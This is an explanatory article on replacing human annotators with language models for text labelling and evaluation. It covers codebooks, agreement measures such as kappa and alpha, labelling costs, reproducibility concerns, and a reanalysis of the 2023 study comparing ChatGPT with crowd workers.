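# Language Models as Annotators and Evaluators in Place of Human Raters

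## Text labels, annotators and measures of agreement

Annotation means assigning a label or score to an item under written instructions. The item might be a newspaper article, a social media post or a chatbot's reply, and the label might be "about taxes", "hateful" or "2 out of 5". The person or program that assigns it is the annotator. For decades annotators were research assistants, subject experts and, more recently, crowd workers, whom researchers pay by the task through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work. A 2023 study found ChatGPT more accurate than MTurk workers on several labelling tasks, and researchers have argued ever since about when a model can replace a human annotator.

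Much of that argument depends on what makes a label good, which varies with the label's purpose. Developers of classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, need labels as training material. A moderation filter, for example, is trained on posts that annotators have marked as abusive or acceptable. Social scientists need labels to measure things. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, whose researchers wanted to know which texts contained, for example, negative campaigning, moral rhetoric, or talk of climate change as a security threat. Once every text has a label, the researcher counts the labels, compares groups or fits a regression. This later step is called the downstream analysis.

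AI developers also need labels to evaluate their systems. An annotator grades a system's answers or picks the better of two, and developers combine these judgments into a score or a ranking. A language model that does this grading is a model judge, and the practice is often called "LLM-as-a-judge". *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes it as a special case of annotation in which the text comes from another model, so the measures of agreement below also apply to judges.

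### From codebook to dataset

Most concepts that annotators label are loose. "Protest", for example, might or might not include a strike, a petition or one person with a placard. A codebook settles such questions by defining each category in writing and explaining how to apply it. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) points out that a single label such as "protest" can have several different written definitions. It recommends a fixed layout that people and machines can both read, with the exact label to return, its definition and, optionally, examples of documents that fit and don't fit. If a model uses the everyday sense of "protest" instead of the written definition, its labels don't measure the variable that the codebook defines.

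*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) illustrates text annotation with dialogues in which a rule-based chatbot asks students to set a study goal for the week. One student wanted to catch up on geography reading. When asked for more detail, the student mentioned two weeks of the textbook or a friend's notes, and proposed to track progress by pages written per day. The annotator scores how specific this goal is using a codebook, here a scoring rubric. An extremely broad goal ("Prepare for the tutorial") scores 0, a goal with some description but some vague terms scores 1, and a goal with nothing vague left unexplained, such as preparing for Friday's tutorial by reading all five assigned articles, scores 2.

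The researcher then turns the rubric into a prompt. This usually consists of a system prompt, which gives the task, the definitions and the answer format, and a user prompt, which contains the dialogue. Fang and colleagues sent the geography dialogue to Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, with a deliberately basic prompt that named the 0-to-2 scale without defining the scores. The model answered with five numbered observations, a conclusion and, at the end, a score of 1.

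A person can easily find that 1, but extracting scores from ten thousand answers with a script is harder, because some will end in "two" and others in "this conversation scores a 2". Researchers therefore prescribe the format in advance, in this case a whole number from 0 to 2 plus a separate field for the reasoning. Software then extracts the number, a step called parsing. The number goes into a table with one row per dialogue, next to an identifier, the text, an expert's score and the student's course grade. An analyst can then check whether students with more specific goals get better grades.

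In nearly every study, researchers choose whether to include examples in the prompt and what temperature to use. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, while a few-shot prompt also includes a handful of examples with their correct labels, which helps most with subtle categories. Temperature controls how randomly the system picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from the probabilities the language model computes for every possible next token. If "1" has a probability of 0.7 and "2" a probability of 0.25, the system always picks "1" at a temperature of 0 but sometimes picks "2" at higher temperatures. Fang and colleagues suggest a temperature of 0 where consistent output matters, but caution that small differences between runs can remain for reasons such as server scheduling.

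### Annotators and reference labels

Human annotators vary widely in skill. Crowd workers are cheap and plentiful, but Nakamura and colleagues note that their labels have tended to be noisier, since they have less training, less expertise and less reason to pay close attention. Trained annotators, often research assistants, have learned a particular labelling scheme. Experts know the subject but are expensive and hard to recruit. The ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues assembled include all three levels, so a claim that a model "matches human annotators" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of annotator it was compared with.

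Researchers score an annotator by comparing its labels with reference labels, also called gold labels, which they treat as correct. Ideally, these come from a consensus of experts or from heavy quality control. When that costs too much, researchers commonly use the combined answers of several annotators. People produce the reference labels in both cases, and Fang and colleagues warn that these labels contain mistakes, and that a model's correct answer will look like an error when the reference label is wrong.

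Accuracy is the simplest score:

accuracy = items where the annotator's label equals the reference label ÷ all items

Percentage agreement is calculated the same way, but without reference labels. It is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label, and it does not show which annotator was right when they differed.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators, A and B, might each mark the same 100 texts as positive or negative for a fairly rare feature, such as a mention of gun control. Each marks 10 texts positive, with 4 in common.

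| | B: positive | B: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: positive | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| A: negative | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 4 + 84 = 88 texts, or 88%, but 84 of those are texts that neither annotator marked positive. Of the 16 texts that at least one annotator marked positive, they agree on only 4.

How often would they agree by luck? If A and B handed out their labels at random, at the rates they actually used, both would say "positive" with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 and both "negative" with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. Chance agreement is the sum, 82%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for it:

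κ = (Ao − Ae) ÷ (1 − Ae)

Ao is the observed agreement and Ae is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 ÷ 0.18 = 0.33, so the annotators achieved a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

The correction depends heavily on how common each label is. If A and B had each marked 50 texts positive and shared 44, they would still agree on 88% of texts, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give a more extreme case. When 95% of items belong to one category, chance agreement is 90.5%, so two annotators who agree on 90% of items agree less often than expected by chance. The number of categories also matters. Random labels spread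 evenly match half the time with two categories and a third of the time with three.

The same effect appears in real tasks. In the replications by Nakamura and colleagues, three doctoral students agreed on 88% of texts when looking for fiscal policy and on 90% when looking for commercial issues. After correction for chance (by Krippendorff's alpha, explained next), the scores were 0.73 for fiscal policy and 0.37 for commercial issues, where few texts were positive. A corrected score is also unstable when labels are rare and there are only 100 texts. In the worked example, if B changed a single label so that the two annotators shared 5 positives, kappa would rise from 0.33 to 0.41. In the evenly balanced version, the same change would raise it from 0.76 to 0.78.

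Cohen's kappa handles two annotators and unordered categories. Krippendorff's alpha covers more ground: any number of annotators, missing labels, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

α = 1 − Do ÷ De

Alpha is 1 − Do ÷ De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, A and B differ on 12 of 100 texts, so Do = 0.12. Together they gave 200 labels, 20 positive and 180 negative. De is the chance that two of these labels, drawn at random without replacement, differ, which is 2 × 20 × 180 ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.181. Alpha is then 1 − 0.12 ÷ 0.181 = 0.34, almost the same as kappa.

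The small gap arises because the second label is drawn from the 199 that remain, a correction for sample size that matters less as the number of texts grows. The coefficients can also differ because alpha pools everyone's labels, whereas kappa keeps each annotator's own rates. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, criticize kappa for this because systematic disagreement can raise it. The worked example shows a small effect of this kind. Suppose A marks only 4 texts positive and B marks 16, including all of A's. They still differ on 12 texts, but B is now the one who marks the text positive every time. Alpha stays at 0.34 and kappa rises to 0.36. Artstein and Poesio think the paradox is overblown, and that the choice of coefficient depends on whether chance agreement means agreement between these two particular annotators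 or between any two. Whichever coefficient is used, detecting a model that assigns a label too often still requires checking how often each annotator used it.

On ordered scales, alpha can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Hayes and Krippendorff describe five people who rated 40 newspaper articles on how a political challenger came across, from 0 (a sure loser) to 3 (a likely winner). Treating the ratings as unrelated categories gave an alpha of 0.48, while treating them as ranks gave 0.76, because most disagreements were only one step apart. By convention, social scientists rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. When Nakamura and colleagues repeated 14 published tasks, 11 fell below 0.667, though their annotators worked without the usual training.

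### Reliability and validity

Accuracy is how closely labels match a reference. Reliability is how closely different annotators' labels match each other, or how closely one annotator's labels match on different occasions. Validity is whether the labels measure the intended concept, and no coefficient can establish this.

Hayes and Krippendorff distinguish stability, the tendency of one annotator to repeat its own labels, from reproducibility, which requires different people working independently from the same instructions to produce the same data. They consider reproducibility the stronger test. Stability is easy to achieve with a language model at a temperature of 0. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) nonetheless recommends treating a labelling model as a "synthetic coder" whose output varies, and assessing it with the same reliability statistics as human coders.

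Stable labels are not necessarily useful. A model that answers "negative" to all 100 texts in the example would produce identical labels if run five times. With A's labels as the reference, its accuracy would be 90%, higher than B's 88%, but it would find none of A's ten positive texts and would be useless for any purpose that involves finding them. Its kappa with A would be 0, because chance agreement is also 90%. Kappa between two of its own runs would be undefined, because chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

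Agreement between separate annotators is harder to achieve, and it can still mislead. Artstein and Poesio note that two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong. On ten of the student dialogues, the basic prompt used by Fang and colleagues produced an alpha of only 0.22 against expert scores. The model scored seven goals one point too high and none too low. Its written reasoning for one of these described the goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable", although the rubric covered only specificity. After several revisions of the prompt, alpha reached 0.89. Comparison with the expert scores revealed this problem, whereas a second model with the same habit would have agreed with the first even though both were measuring the wrong thing.

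Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, found a large gap of this kind in real data. They had a Qwen model score 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on AI regulation for concern about safety, about rights and about explainability. The senders had also answered survey questions about their concerns. Five runs of the model agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations (a measure of agreement for numerical scores) above 0.99, but the scores' correlations with the senders' survey answers were only between 0.03 and 0.18. These were low partly because the prompt asked whether a text talked about safety risks, while the survey asked how worried the respondent was. The researchers also acknowledge that the survey answers are not ground truth. Still, comparing the five runs alone would not have revealed the mismatch with the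 survey.

A label can even be true but invalid, if the text doesn't support it. For *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short texts about people who shared a name with one of 995 public figures. Some texts gave no hint of the person's job, age or country and said only, for instance, that the person had joined a community choir. The instructions required "cannot determine" in such cases. One of three models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, gave the public figure's occupation 17 percentage points more often when the text used that figure's name than when it used an invented one. Of its unsupported labels, 98.6% were correct about the public figure, so a check against outside records would have passed them. When a text contradicted what the models had stored about the public figure, all three followed the text. Replacing names with a placeholder removed the effect but made the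 labelling of gender somewhat worse.

A stricter codebook can make labels more reliable but less valid. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of counting occurrences of a keyword, a rule that anyone can replicate exactly but that usually misses much of the concept. Leaving more to annotators' judgement brings the labels closer to the concept, but annotators then disagree, partly because some texts are ambiguous. The trade-off is most difficult for contested categories such as hate speech, where people disagree about the concept itself. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that the validity of model labels is hard to establish in such tasks, and that models can hide disagreement researchers ought to see, because they tend to agree with one another more than people do.

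## The case for replacing human raters with language models

Human labels are expensive and slow to collect, and labels from crowd workers are often noisy. A language model can label thousands of texts in minutes for a few dollars, usually gives the same labels when run again, and works in many languages. Price has probably been the most persuasive argument. If a model's labels cost a fiftieth as much as a person's, they can be worth having even when more of them are wrong, because the same budget buys fifty times as many.

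### Cheap training labels from GPT-3

Researchers made the cost argument before ChatGPT existed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?*, used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to label training data. They estimated the human price from Google's labelling service, at about $0.11 for a text of up to 50 tokens. OpenAI charged $0.00004 per token, including the tokens of any examples in the prompt. Sentences from movie reviews averaged 19.3 tokens, so a prompt with two examples and one new sentence cost

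19.3 × 3 × $0.00004 = $0.0023

which is about 1/48 of the human price.

Because GPT-3 made more mistakes than people, Wang and colleagues compared ways to spend a fixed labeling budget. They bought human labels, GPT-3 labels or a mixture, trained a smaller model on them, and tested it on human-labeled texts. For movie reviews, $1.10 bought 10 human labels or roughly 480 from GPT-3. The model trained on those GPT-3 labels was as accurate as one trained on $27.50 of human labels, a saving of 96%. Across nine tasks, including summarizing news and sorting articles by topic, the savings ranged from 50% to 96%.

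Those figures hold only for small budgets. With larger ones, human labels produced better models. The comparison also slightly favoured GPT-3, because Wang and colleagues reported its best result from several prompt lengths and mixtures, while purely human labelling had no such options to choose from. But they also favoured human labelling by pricing it at one label per text, when many datasets combine labels from several people. They advised against using GPT-3 for high-stakes cases such as identifying toxic language.

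The best results came from combining labels from GPT-3 and people. GPT-3 returned a confidence score with each label, and people relabelled the texts with the lowest scores. On a task that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, this method reached 80% accuracy, compared with 77% when people labelled a random share of the texts at the same cost of $2.20.

*Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2022) tested three ways of making training data with a newer version of GPT-3, text-davinci-003. The model labelled existing texts, wrote new texts to fit a given label (such as positive movie reviews), or wrote new texts around entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, on each dataset and scored it on texts that people had labelled. The table gives BERT's scores out of 100, with the cost of the training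 data in brackets. Scores are comparable only within a row. Where the researchers tried several prompts, the table shows the best result.

| Task | GPT-3 labels existing texts | GPT-3 writes new texts | GPT-3 writes from Wikidata | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of movie reviews (2 labels) | 87.8 ($11) | 73.8 ($1) | 68.0 ($7) | 88.5 ($221–300) |
| Opinions about parts of a laptop | 50.3 ($11) | 29.8 ($9) | 11.4 ($14) | 59.3 ($130–200) |
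| Names in texts about AI (14 types) | 23.1 ($15) | 41.4 ($14) | 47.2 ($14) | 42.0 ($17–43) |
| Relation between two named things (64 labels) | 0.2 ($25) | 67.7 ($99) | 58.0 ($89) | 34.2 ($101–200) |

Labelling existing texts worked well when there were few labels and the differences between them were clear. For movie reviews, it scored within a point of human labels at about a twentieth of the cost. Doubling the number of texts to 6,000 raised the score to 89.3, higher than the score for 3,000 human labels. Labelling failed almost completely with 64 possible relations, because the prompt had to list every relation and had room for only one example of each. Writing new texts avoided this problem because each prompt dealt with a single relation.

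The human score in the last row comes from only 704 labelled texts, the number that a comparable budget could buy. With 12,800 human labels, the same as the number of texts GPT-3 produced, the score was 85, but those labels cost at least $1,828. Human labels were usually better when the number of texts was equal.

Generated texts also don't help a researcher who wants to know how often real newspapers mention immigration. They can be used to train a classifier, but a person or a model still has to label the newspapers. Only the first column is relevant to that task, and its results were mixed. The failure with 64 relations may be weak evidence about current models. GPT-3 accepted a few thousand tokens at most, while Anthropic's *Pricing* describes models that accept a million, so a full codebook with many examples now fits easily.

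### What 100,000 labels cost

Suppose a label costs $0.003 from a model and $0.09 from a person, thirty times as much. Labelling 100,000 texts then costs $300 with the model and $9,000 with people. A ratio of thirty is plausible for the period. The ratio was about 48 for the movie reviews above, and *Utilising a Large Language Model to Annotate Subject Metadata* (Zhang, Wu and Zhang, 2023) cites a ratio of twenty from the first well-known comparison of ChatGPT with MTurk workers.

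The $300 excludes the cost of checking the labels' quality. The researcher needs a validation sample to check them against, which is a random subset of the texts that people label independently. If three trained annotators each label 1,000 texts at a minute per text, the work takes 50 hours and adds $1,000 at $20 an hour. This raises the total to $1,300 and reduces the saving from 97% to 86%.

The validation sample costs about the same however many texts the model labels, so it adds the most per text in small projects. The model saves $0.087 per text compared with crowd workers, so it must label about 11,500 texts to recover the sample's $1,000 cost. For fewer texts, crowd workers are cheaper, at least for a researcher willing to trust their labels without a similar check.

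MTurk is no longer a guide to the current price of human labels because the platform closed on 30 September 2026, according to a notice from Amazon Mechanical Turk (2026). Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants, requires them to pay at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. According to the vendor Usercall's *Prolific Cost*, the platform charges academics a further 33.3% fee, which brings the total to $16 an hour at the recommended minimum. In Ding and colleagues' cost estimates, people needed about 20 seconds per movie-review sentence. At that speed a label costs just under $0.09, so the $9,000 in the example is still about right for very short texts.

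Model prices vary far more. The next table assumes a 500-token prompt, containing the codebook and the text, and a 10-token answer. The last column adds 500 tokens of written reasoning per text, which the companies bill as output. The prices come from OpenAI's *Pricing*, Anthropic's price list and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, as of autumn 2026.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 100,000 labels | 100,000 labels with reasoning |
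|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | $0.05 / $0.40 | $3 | $23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $11 | $71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $55 | $305 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $440 | $2,440 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $550 | $3,050 |

Both companies also offer half-price processing for work that can wait. Even at full price, the most expensive option in the table costs about a third as much as the crowd. The small models label so cheaply that nearly all the money goes on the validation sample, so the main budget decision is how many texts people check.

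### Speed, repeatability, languages and weak crowd labels

In Ding and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3 labelled 3,000 movie-review sentences in 14 minutes, while people would have needed 1,000 minutes, not counting training. A larger team could finish sooner, but speed matters most when the labelling instructions change. If a researcher realizes halfway through that the definition of "protest" should exclude strikes, a model can relabel everything the same afternoon, whereas a human team has to start again.

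A model also doesn't get tired or leave the project, and at a temperature of 0 it gives nearly the same labels every time. Those labels can still be wrong, and they stay consistent only as long as the model doesn't change. In the Polytechnique Insights interview *Is generative AI a winning tool for research?*, economics doctoral student Arnault Chatelain cited research that repeated the same tasks on the same model over several months and got very different results.

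A project with texts in ten languages needs annotators who can read each of them, while a model may handle all ten with one prompt. Early evidence for this was limited. Ding and colleagues wrote that GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could label texts in "a multitude of languages", but they showed only one Chinese news item and one French movie review, both of which all three models labeled correctly.

Crowd labels take some effort to make usable. For *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation*, Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues (2024) admitted only US-based MTurk workers with Amazon's "Master" status, at least 50 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%. They had two workers label each text and capped each worker at a fifth of the texts in a task. Some crowd workers have also used language models to do the work, so researchers paid human rates for a model's labels.

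### How widely researchers accepted the case

Most of the methodological literature favoured model labelling. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, searched five databases and narrowed 1,592 papers to 93, published between 2022 and 2025, that tested language models on social science labelling tasks or gave advice about using them. Of these, 85 (91.4%) recommended model labelling, at least under certain conditions, and 8 advised against it.

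Of the 85 papers that recommended model labelling, 48 (56.5%) disregarded validation. The rest mostly relied on simple performance scores, and only four papers mentioned that labelling errors could lead to false conclusions in downstream analysis. In the worked example, skipping validation reduces the cost from $1,300 to $300, so advice that leaves it out understates the cost of model labelling.

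The 91.4% is the share of papers about the method that recommended it, whether enthusiastically or with strict conditions, not the share of social scientists who have replaced their annotators. Still, the support wasn't based on price alone, since 77 of the 93 papers had tested models on real datasets. Over 80% of the papers had tested models from OpenAI's GPT family, and far fewer had tried models that researchers can download.

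### The workers' response

Some of the first objections came from the annotators themselves. In April 2023, Turkopticon, an organization of MTurk workers, responded to news reports that ChatGPT labelled text more accurately than they did. Its *Beware the Hype* (2023) pointed out that the study behind the reports covered only classifying tweets and had not yet been peer reviewed. The workers also argued that ChatGPT itself depends on human annotators, who check its output and know what people currently consider respectful or acceptable.

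The point about tweets was fair, and only tests on other material could answer it. Models do depend on human work, but a model trained with the help of thousands of annotators could still replace annotators in labeling a particular set of texts. The argument about dependence is stronger for labels that rest on changing norms, such as what counts as an insult, because a model's training data may be out of date.

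Turkopticon also objected to how clients explained poor crowd labels. MTurk hid workers from the clients who posted tasks, and when results were poor, clients often assumed that the workers were bots or unskilled instead of checking how they had designed the task. If the workers are right, some of the noise in crowd labels comes from unclear instructions, and a model given the same instructions may misread them too, but more consistently. The workers also feared that clients would come to see them purely as a cost to cut. Amazon has since closed MTurk, but the notice quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* mentions only an internal assessment, so the closure doesn't show that language models took the work.

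### Closed models, privacy and reproducibility

Other objections don't depend on how accurate the labels are. In 2024, the sociologist Étienne Ollion and colleagues, including Chatelain, warned about research that depends on closed models, which run on a company's servers and which outsiders cannot inspect or keep. In the Polytechnique Insights interview, Chatelain's main reasons were that companies change or withdraw these models, which makes the work impossible to repeat, and that using them means sending texts to a private company, which researchers should avoid with sensitive material such as health data.

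Companies can withdraw a model with little notice. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* describes how OpenAI announced on a Monday that it would end support by that Thursday for Codex, a model that about a hundred academic papers had used. The GPT-3 results in this section have the same problem, because OpenAI's current price list no longer includes text-davinci-003. A researcher who doubts Ding and colleagues' table can't simply buy the same labels again.

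Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, partly solve this problem. A researcher can store the exact version, run it years later and keep confidential texts on a local machine. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) call for psychologists to prioritize these models and standardize how they report using them. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) add that the validity of an experiment's conclusions often depends on information currently available only for open-weight models.

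Chatelain called for using open models by default but acknowledged that they need suitable computers, storage and energy, and that nobody can fully explain their answers either. Accuracy was another concern, at least with the models of 2024. On eleven tasks with tweets and news articles, Alizadeh and colleagues found that open models from the LLaMA and FLAN families had to be fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) before they could match or beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 given instructions alone. Fine-tuning took between 50 and 1,500 labelled texts, so people still had to do some of the labelling.

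GPT-3.5 did even better when Alizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned it the same way. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and has closed it to new users, but anyone with the hardware can still fine-tune the open models.

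## The 2023 study comparing ChatGPT with crowd workers

In early 2023, researchers had little systematic evidence on how ChatGPT's labels compared in quality with the ones they bought on MTurk. *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared the two using texts that research assistants had labelled for an earlier project. The three researchers, from the University of Zurich's political science department, gave the same texts and instructions to MTurk workers and to ChatGPT, then counted how often each reproduced the assistants' labels. The first version of their paper prompted the news reports that Turkopticon objected to. The final version appeared in July 2023 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

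### The texts and the labelling tasks

Most of the 6,183 texts were about content moderation, the screening of users' posts by social media platforms. The researchers did not run every task on every dataset. The table shows the eleven combinations of task and dataset listed in *Open-Source Large Language Models Outperform Crowd Workers and Approach ChatGPT* (Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same group on the same texts.

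| Dataset | Texts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets on content moderation, January 2020 to April 2021 | 2,382 | Relevance, topic, stance, problem or solution, policy frame |
| Tweets by members of the US Congress, 2017 to 2022 | 1,856 | Relevance, policy frame |
| Newspaper articles on content moderation, January 2020 to April 2021 | 1,606 | Relevance, problem or solution |
| Tweets on content moderation, January 2023 | 339 | Relevance, problem or solution |

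For relevance, the annotator decides whether a text is about content moderation or, for the Congress tweets, about politics. Under the codebook, a tweet by Donald Trump that Twitter had marked as "disputed" counts as irrelevant, because it is an example of moderated content but doesn't discuss moderation. For topic, the annotator chooses among six options, such as Trump's suspension from social media or requests to Twitter's support account. Stance is the text's position on Section 230, the US law that shields websites from legal responsibility for what their users post. In the problem-or-solution task, the annotator decides whether a text presents content moderation as a threat (to free speech, say), as a protection against harmful posts, or as neither. The policy-frame task has fourteen frames, including the economy, morality, and health and safety.

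The reference labels came from trained political science students, two of whom labelled each text independently. Two MTurk workers also labelled each text. The workers were US-based "Masters" who had passed the filters that the group reused in its 2024 study. The researchers used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) in March, April and May 2023. They sent it each text in a fresh chat with the codebook's instructions, and left out prompting techniques such as telling it to think step by step, so that it had the same information as the workers. It labelled each text four times, twice at a temperature of 1 and twice at 0.2.

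### What the researchers reported

ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than MTurk workers. On relevance, its accuracy was 70% for the older content moderation tweets, 81% for the newspaper articles, 83% for the Congress tweets and 59% for the tweets from 2023.

The researchers also measured how often two annotators of the same kind chose the same label. MTurk workers agreed on 56% of texts and trained annotators on 79%. Two runs of ChatGPT agreed on 91% at a temperature of 1 and on 97% at 0.2. These figures are raw percentages averaged over tasks with two to fourteen labels, and they are not corrected for chance agreement.

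ChatGPT tended to be more accurate on tasks where the trained annotators agreed more (a correlation of 0.46), but its lead over MTurk workers tended to be larger where they agreed less (−0.37). Gilardi and colleagues suggest the second correlation may mean that the model's advantage grows with task difficulty. Neither correlation is strong evidence, because the study covered so few tasks.

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli released the preprint, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, on 28 March 2023. It covered only the 2,382 older tweets. ChatGPT beat MTurk on four of five tasks, all but topic. The two were almost level on relevance, but on stance and both framing tasks ChatGPT's accuracy was between 2.2 and 3.4 times MTurk's. The published version added the other three datasets and reported ChatGPT's 25-point average lead instead of "four out of five tasks". It had also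 been peer-reviewed and was no longer limited to tweets, which partly answered Turkopticon's criticism.

### When two crowd workers disagreed

Some of the 25 points come from the way the researchers scored the crowd. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) reran the relevance task from the study's replication archive. They report that a tweet counted as an error for MTurk if the two workers who labelled it disagreed, a rule that the study's main text doesn't spell out.

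On the older tweets, MTurk's accuracy on relevance was 71.2%. ChatGPT's was 72.8% at a temperature of 1 and 70.2% at 0.2. (Answering "irrelevant" every time would have scored 53.8%.) But the two workers agreed on only 79.2% of tweets, so most of the crowd's "errors" were splits. When two people split on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right. Giving half credit for each split shows how often a single worker was right:

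71.2% + ½ × (share of scored tweets on which the workers split) = 79% to 82%

The range reflects how many of the splits fell on tweets that the trained annotators also disagreed on, which the researchers did not score. ChatGPT might also have lost points when its two runs differed, but half credit for those tweets would raise its accuracy only to about 77%. So an average MTurk worker was probably more accurate than ChatGPT on this task.

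The rule barely lowers a consistent annotator's accuracy, even if the annotator is consistently wrong. When Denney and DiGiuseppe applied the rule to four runs of JEV, a commercial classification model, the model's accuracy fell by 0.8 points because the runs nearly always matched.

The scoring rule can't explain ChatGPT's lead on stance, however. ChatGPT scored 78.7%, at least 2.2 times MTurk's score, so MTurk scored at most 36%. The assumption most favorable to the workers is that both were right on 36% of tweets and exactly one was right on all the others. A single worker would then have been right 68% of the time on average, still more than ten points behind ChatGPT.

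It is harder to estimate how much counting disagreements as errors lowered the crowd's overall average accuracy. MTurk workers agreed on 56% of texts across the tasks, so if the rule applied throughout, roughly 44% of texts counted against the crowd regardless of the individual labels. But with fourteen frames to choose from, both workers may often have been wrong when they disagreed, and the rule would not have changed the result for those texts.

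The rule has some justification, since two conflicting labels are unusable if a researcher has no way to choose between them, but researchers usually ask a third worker and take the majority. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) notes that critics faulted comparisons of this kind for departing from standard crowdsourcing practice.

### Why the trained annotators could not lose

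The study measured accuracy as agreement with the trained annotators' labels, so it could not have shown ChatGPT to be more accurate than they were.

The researchers also scored only the texts on which both trained annotators agreed. This is a sensible way to get a clean reference, but it removes many of the hard cases. On the fourteen policy frames, the annotators agreed on about half of the original tweets, so the reported accuracy applies only to that half. Someone using ChatGPT to label a whole collection would need labels for the other half too. It is less clear that excluding these texts favoured ChatGPT over MTurk, because they were excluded for both.

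Stance shows how easily the numbers mislead. ChatGPT's accuracy was 78.7% and the trained annotators agreed with each other on 78.3% of tweets, which makes the model look as good as another trained person. But the first figure covers only the tweets on which the annotators agreed. Over all the tweets, ChatGPT matched both of them on

0.783 × 0.787 = 61.6%

On the remaining 21.7%, the two annotators gave different labels, so ChatGPT could match at most one of them. This adds at most 10.9 points, half of 21.7, to its average agreement with a single annotator. That average can therefore be no higher than about 72%, compared with 78% agreement between the annotators.

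The gap is much wider on relevance. The trained annotators agreed with each other on 93.9% of the older tweets, while by the same calculation ChatGPT's average agreement with each of them was at most about 71%. Based on these figures, a research team that could afford trained students had no reason to expect the same quality from GPT-3.5.

### Two runs of one model are not two coders

The 97% figure is also easy to misread. Gilardi and colleagues called it "intercoder agreement" and reported that ChatGPT scored higher than both groups of people on every task. But the human scores compare two people who read the codebook separately, while ChatGPT's compares repeated runs of the same model. Hayes and Krippendorff call this second kind of agreement stability, and it is a weaker test of reliability.

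A fairer comparison would have one person label the same texts twice, to measure how well they agree with themselves. *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) did this for news topics, hiding the first labels from the annotator. GPT-4o was still more consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93 between its two rounds, compared with about 0.80 for the person.

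Using different models is closer to using different coders than rerunning one model is, and different models agree less than repeated runs do. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) used a shared codebook and found an average alpha of 0.78 to 0.91 across repeated runs of the same model, depending on the model, but an alpha of only 0.66 to 0.72 between models. Each model applied the categories consistently across runs but differently from the other models.

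More consistent labels weren't always more accurate in the Zurich data either. Gilardi and colleagues recommended lower temperatures because agreement and accuracy had a correlation of 0.36 across their tests. But when ChatGPT labeled the older tweets for relevance, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raised agreement between runs from 92% to 95% while accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.2%.

### The 59% result and the memorisation check

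Language models learn from web text, which may include old tweets. If a tweet and the discussion around it were in ChatGPT's training data, ChatGPT might label that tweet more accurately than a new one. Gilardi and colleagues therefore collected 500 tweets from January 2023, which were probably too recent to be in the training data, and kept the 339 in English. A sharp fall in accuracy on these tweets would have suggested that prior exposure had inflated the results on older ones.

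ChatGPT's score on the relevance task fell from 70% to 59%, but it still did much better than MTurk on the problem-or-solution task. The researchers concluded that memorisation didn't seem to be a major issue and attributed the fall to the prompt. ChatGPT had misclassified tweets about the suspension of particular users, and the prompt contained no examples of such tweets.

The codebook makes this explanation believable. It defines content moderation as the screening of posted content, and its relevance instructions mention platforms' rules, government regulation and mild measures such as flagging, but not account suspension, so a careful newcomer might have made the same mistake. In their July 2023 follow-up, Alizadeh and colleagues added "account suspension" to the definition, and ChatGPT did best on these tweets when the prompt included worked examples.

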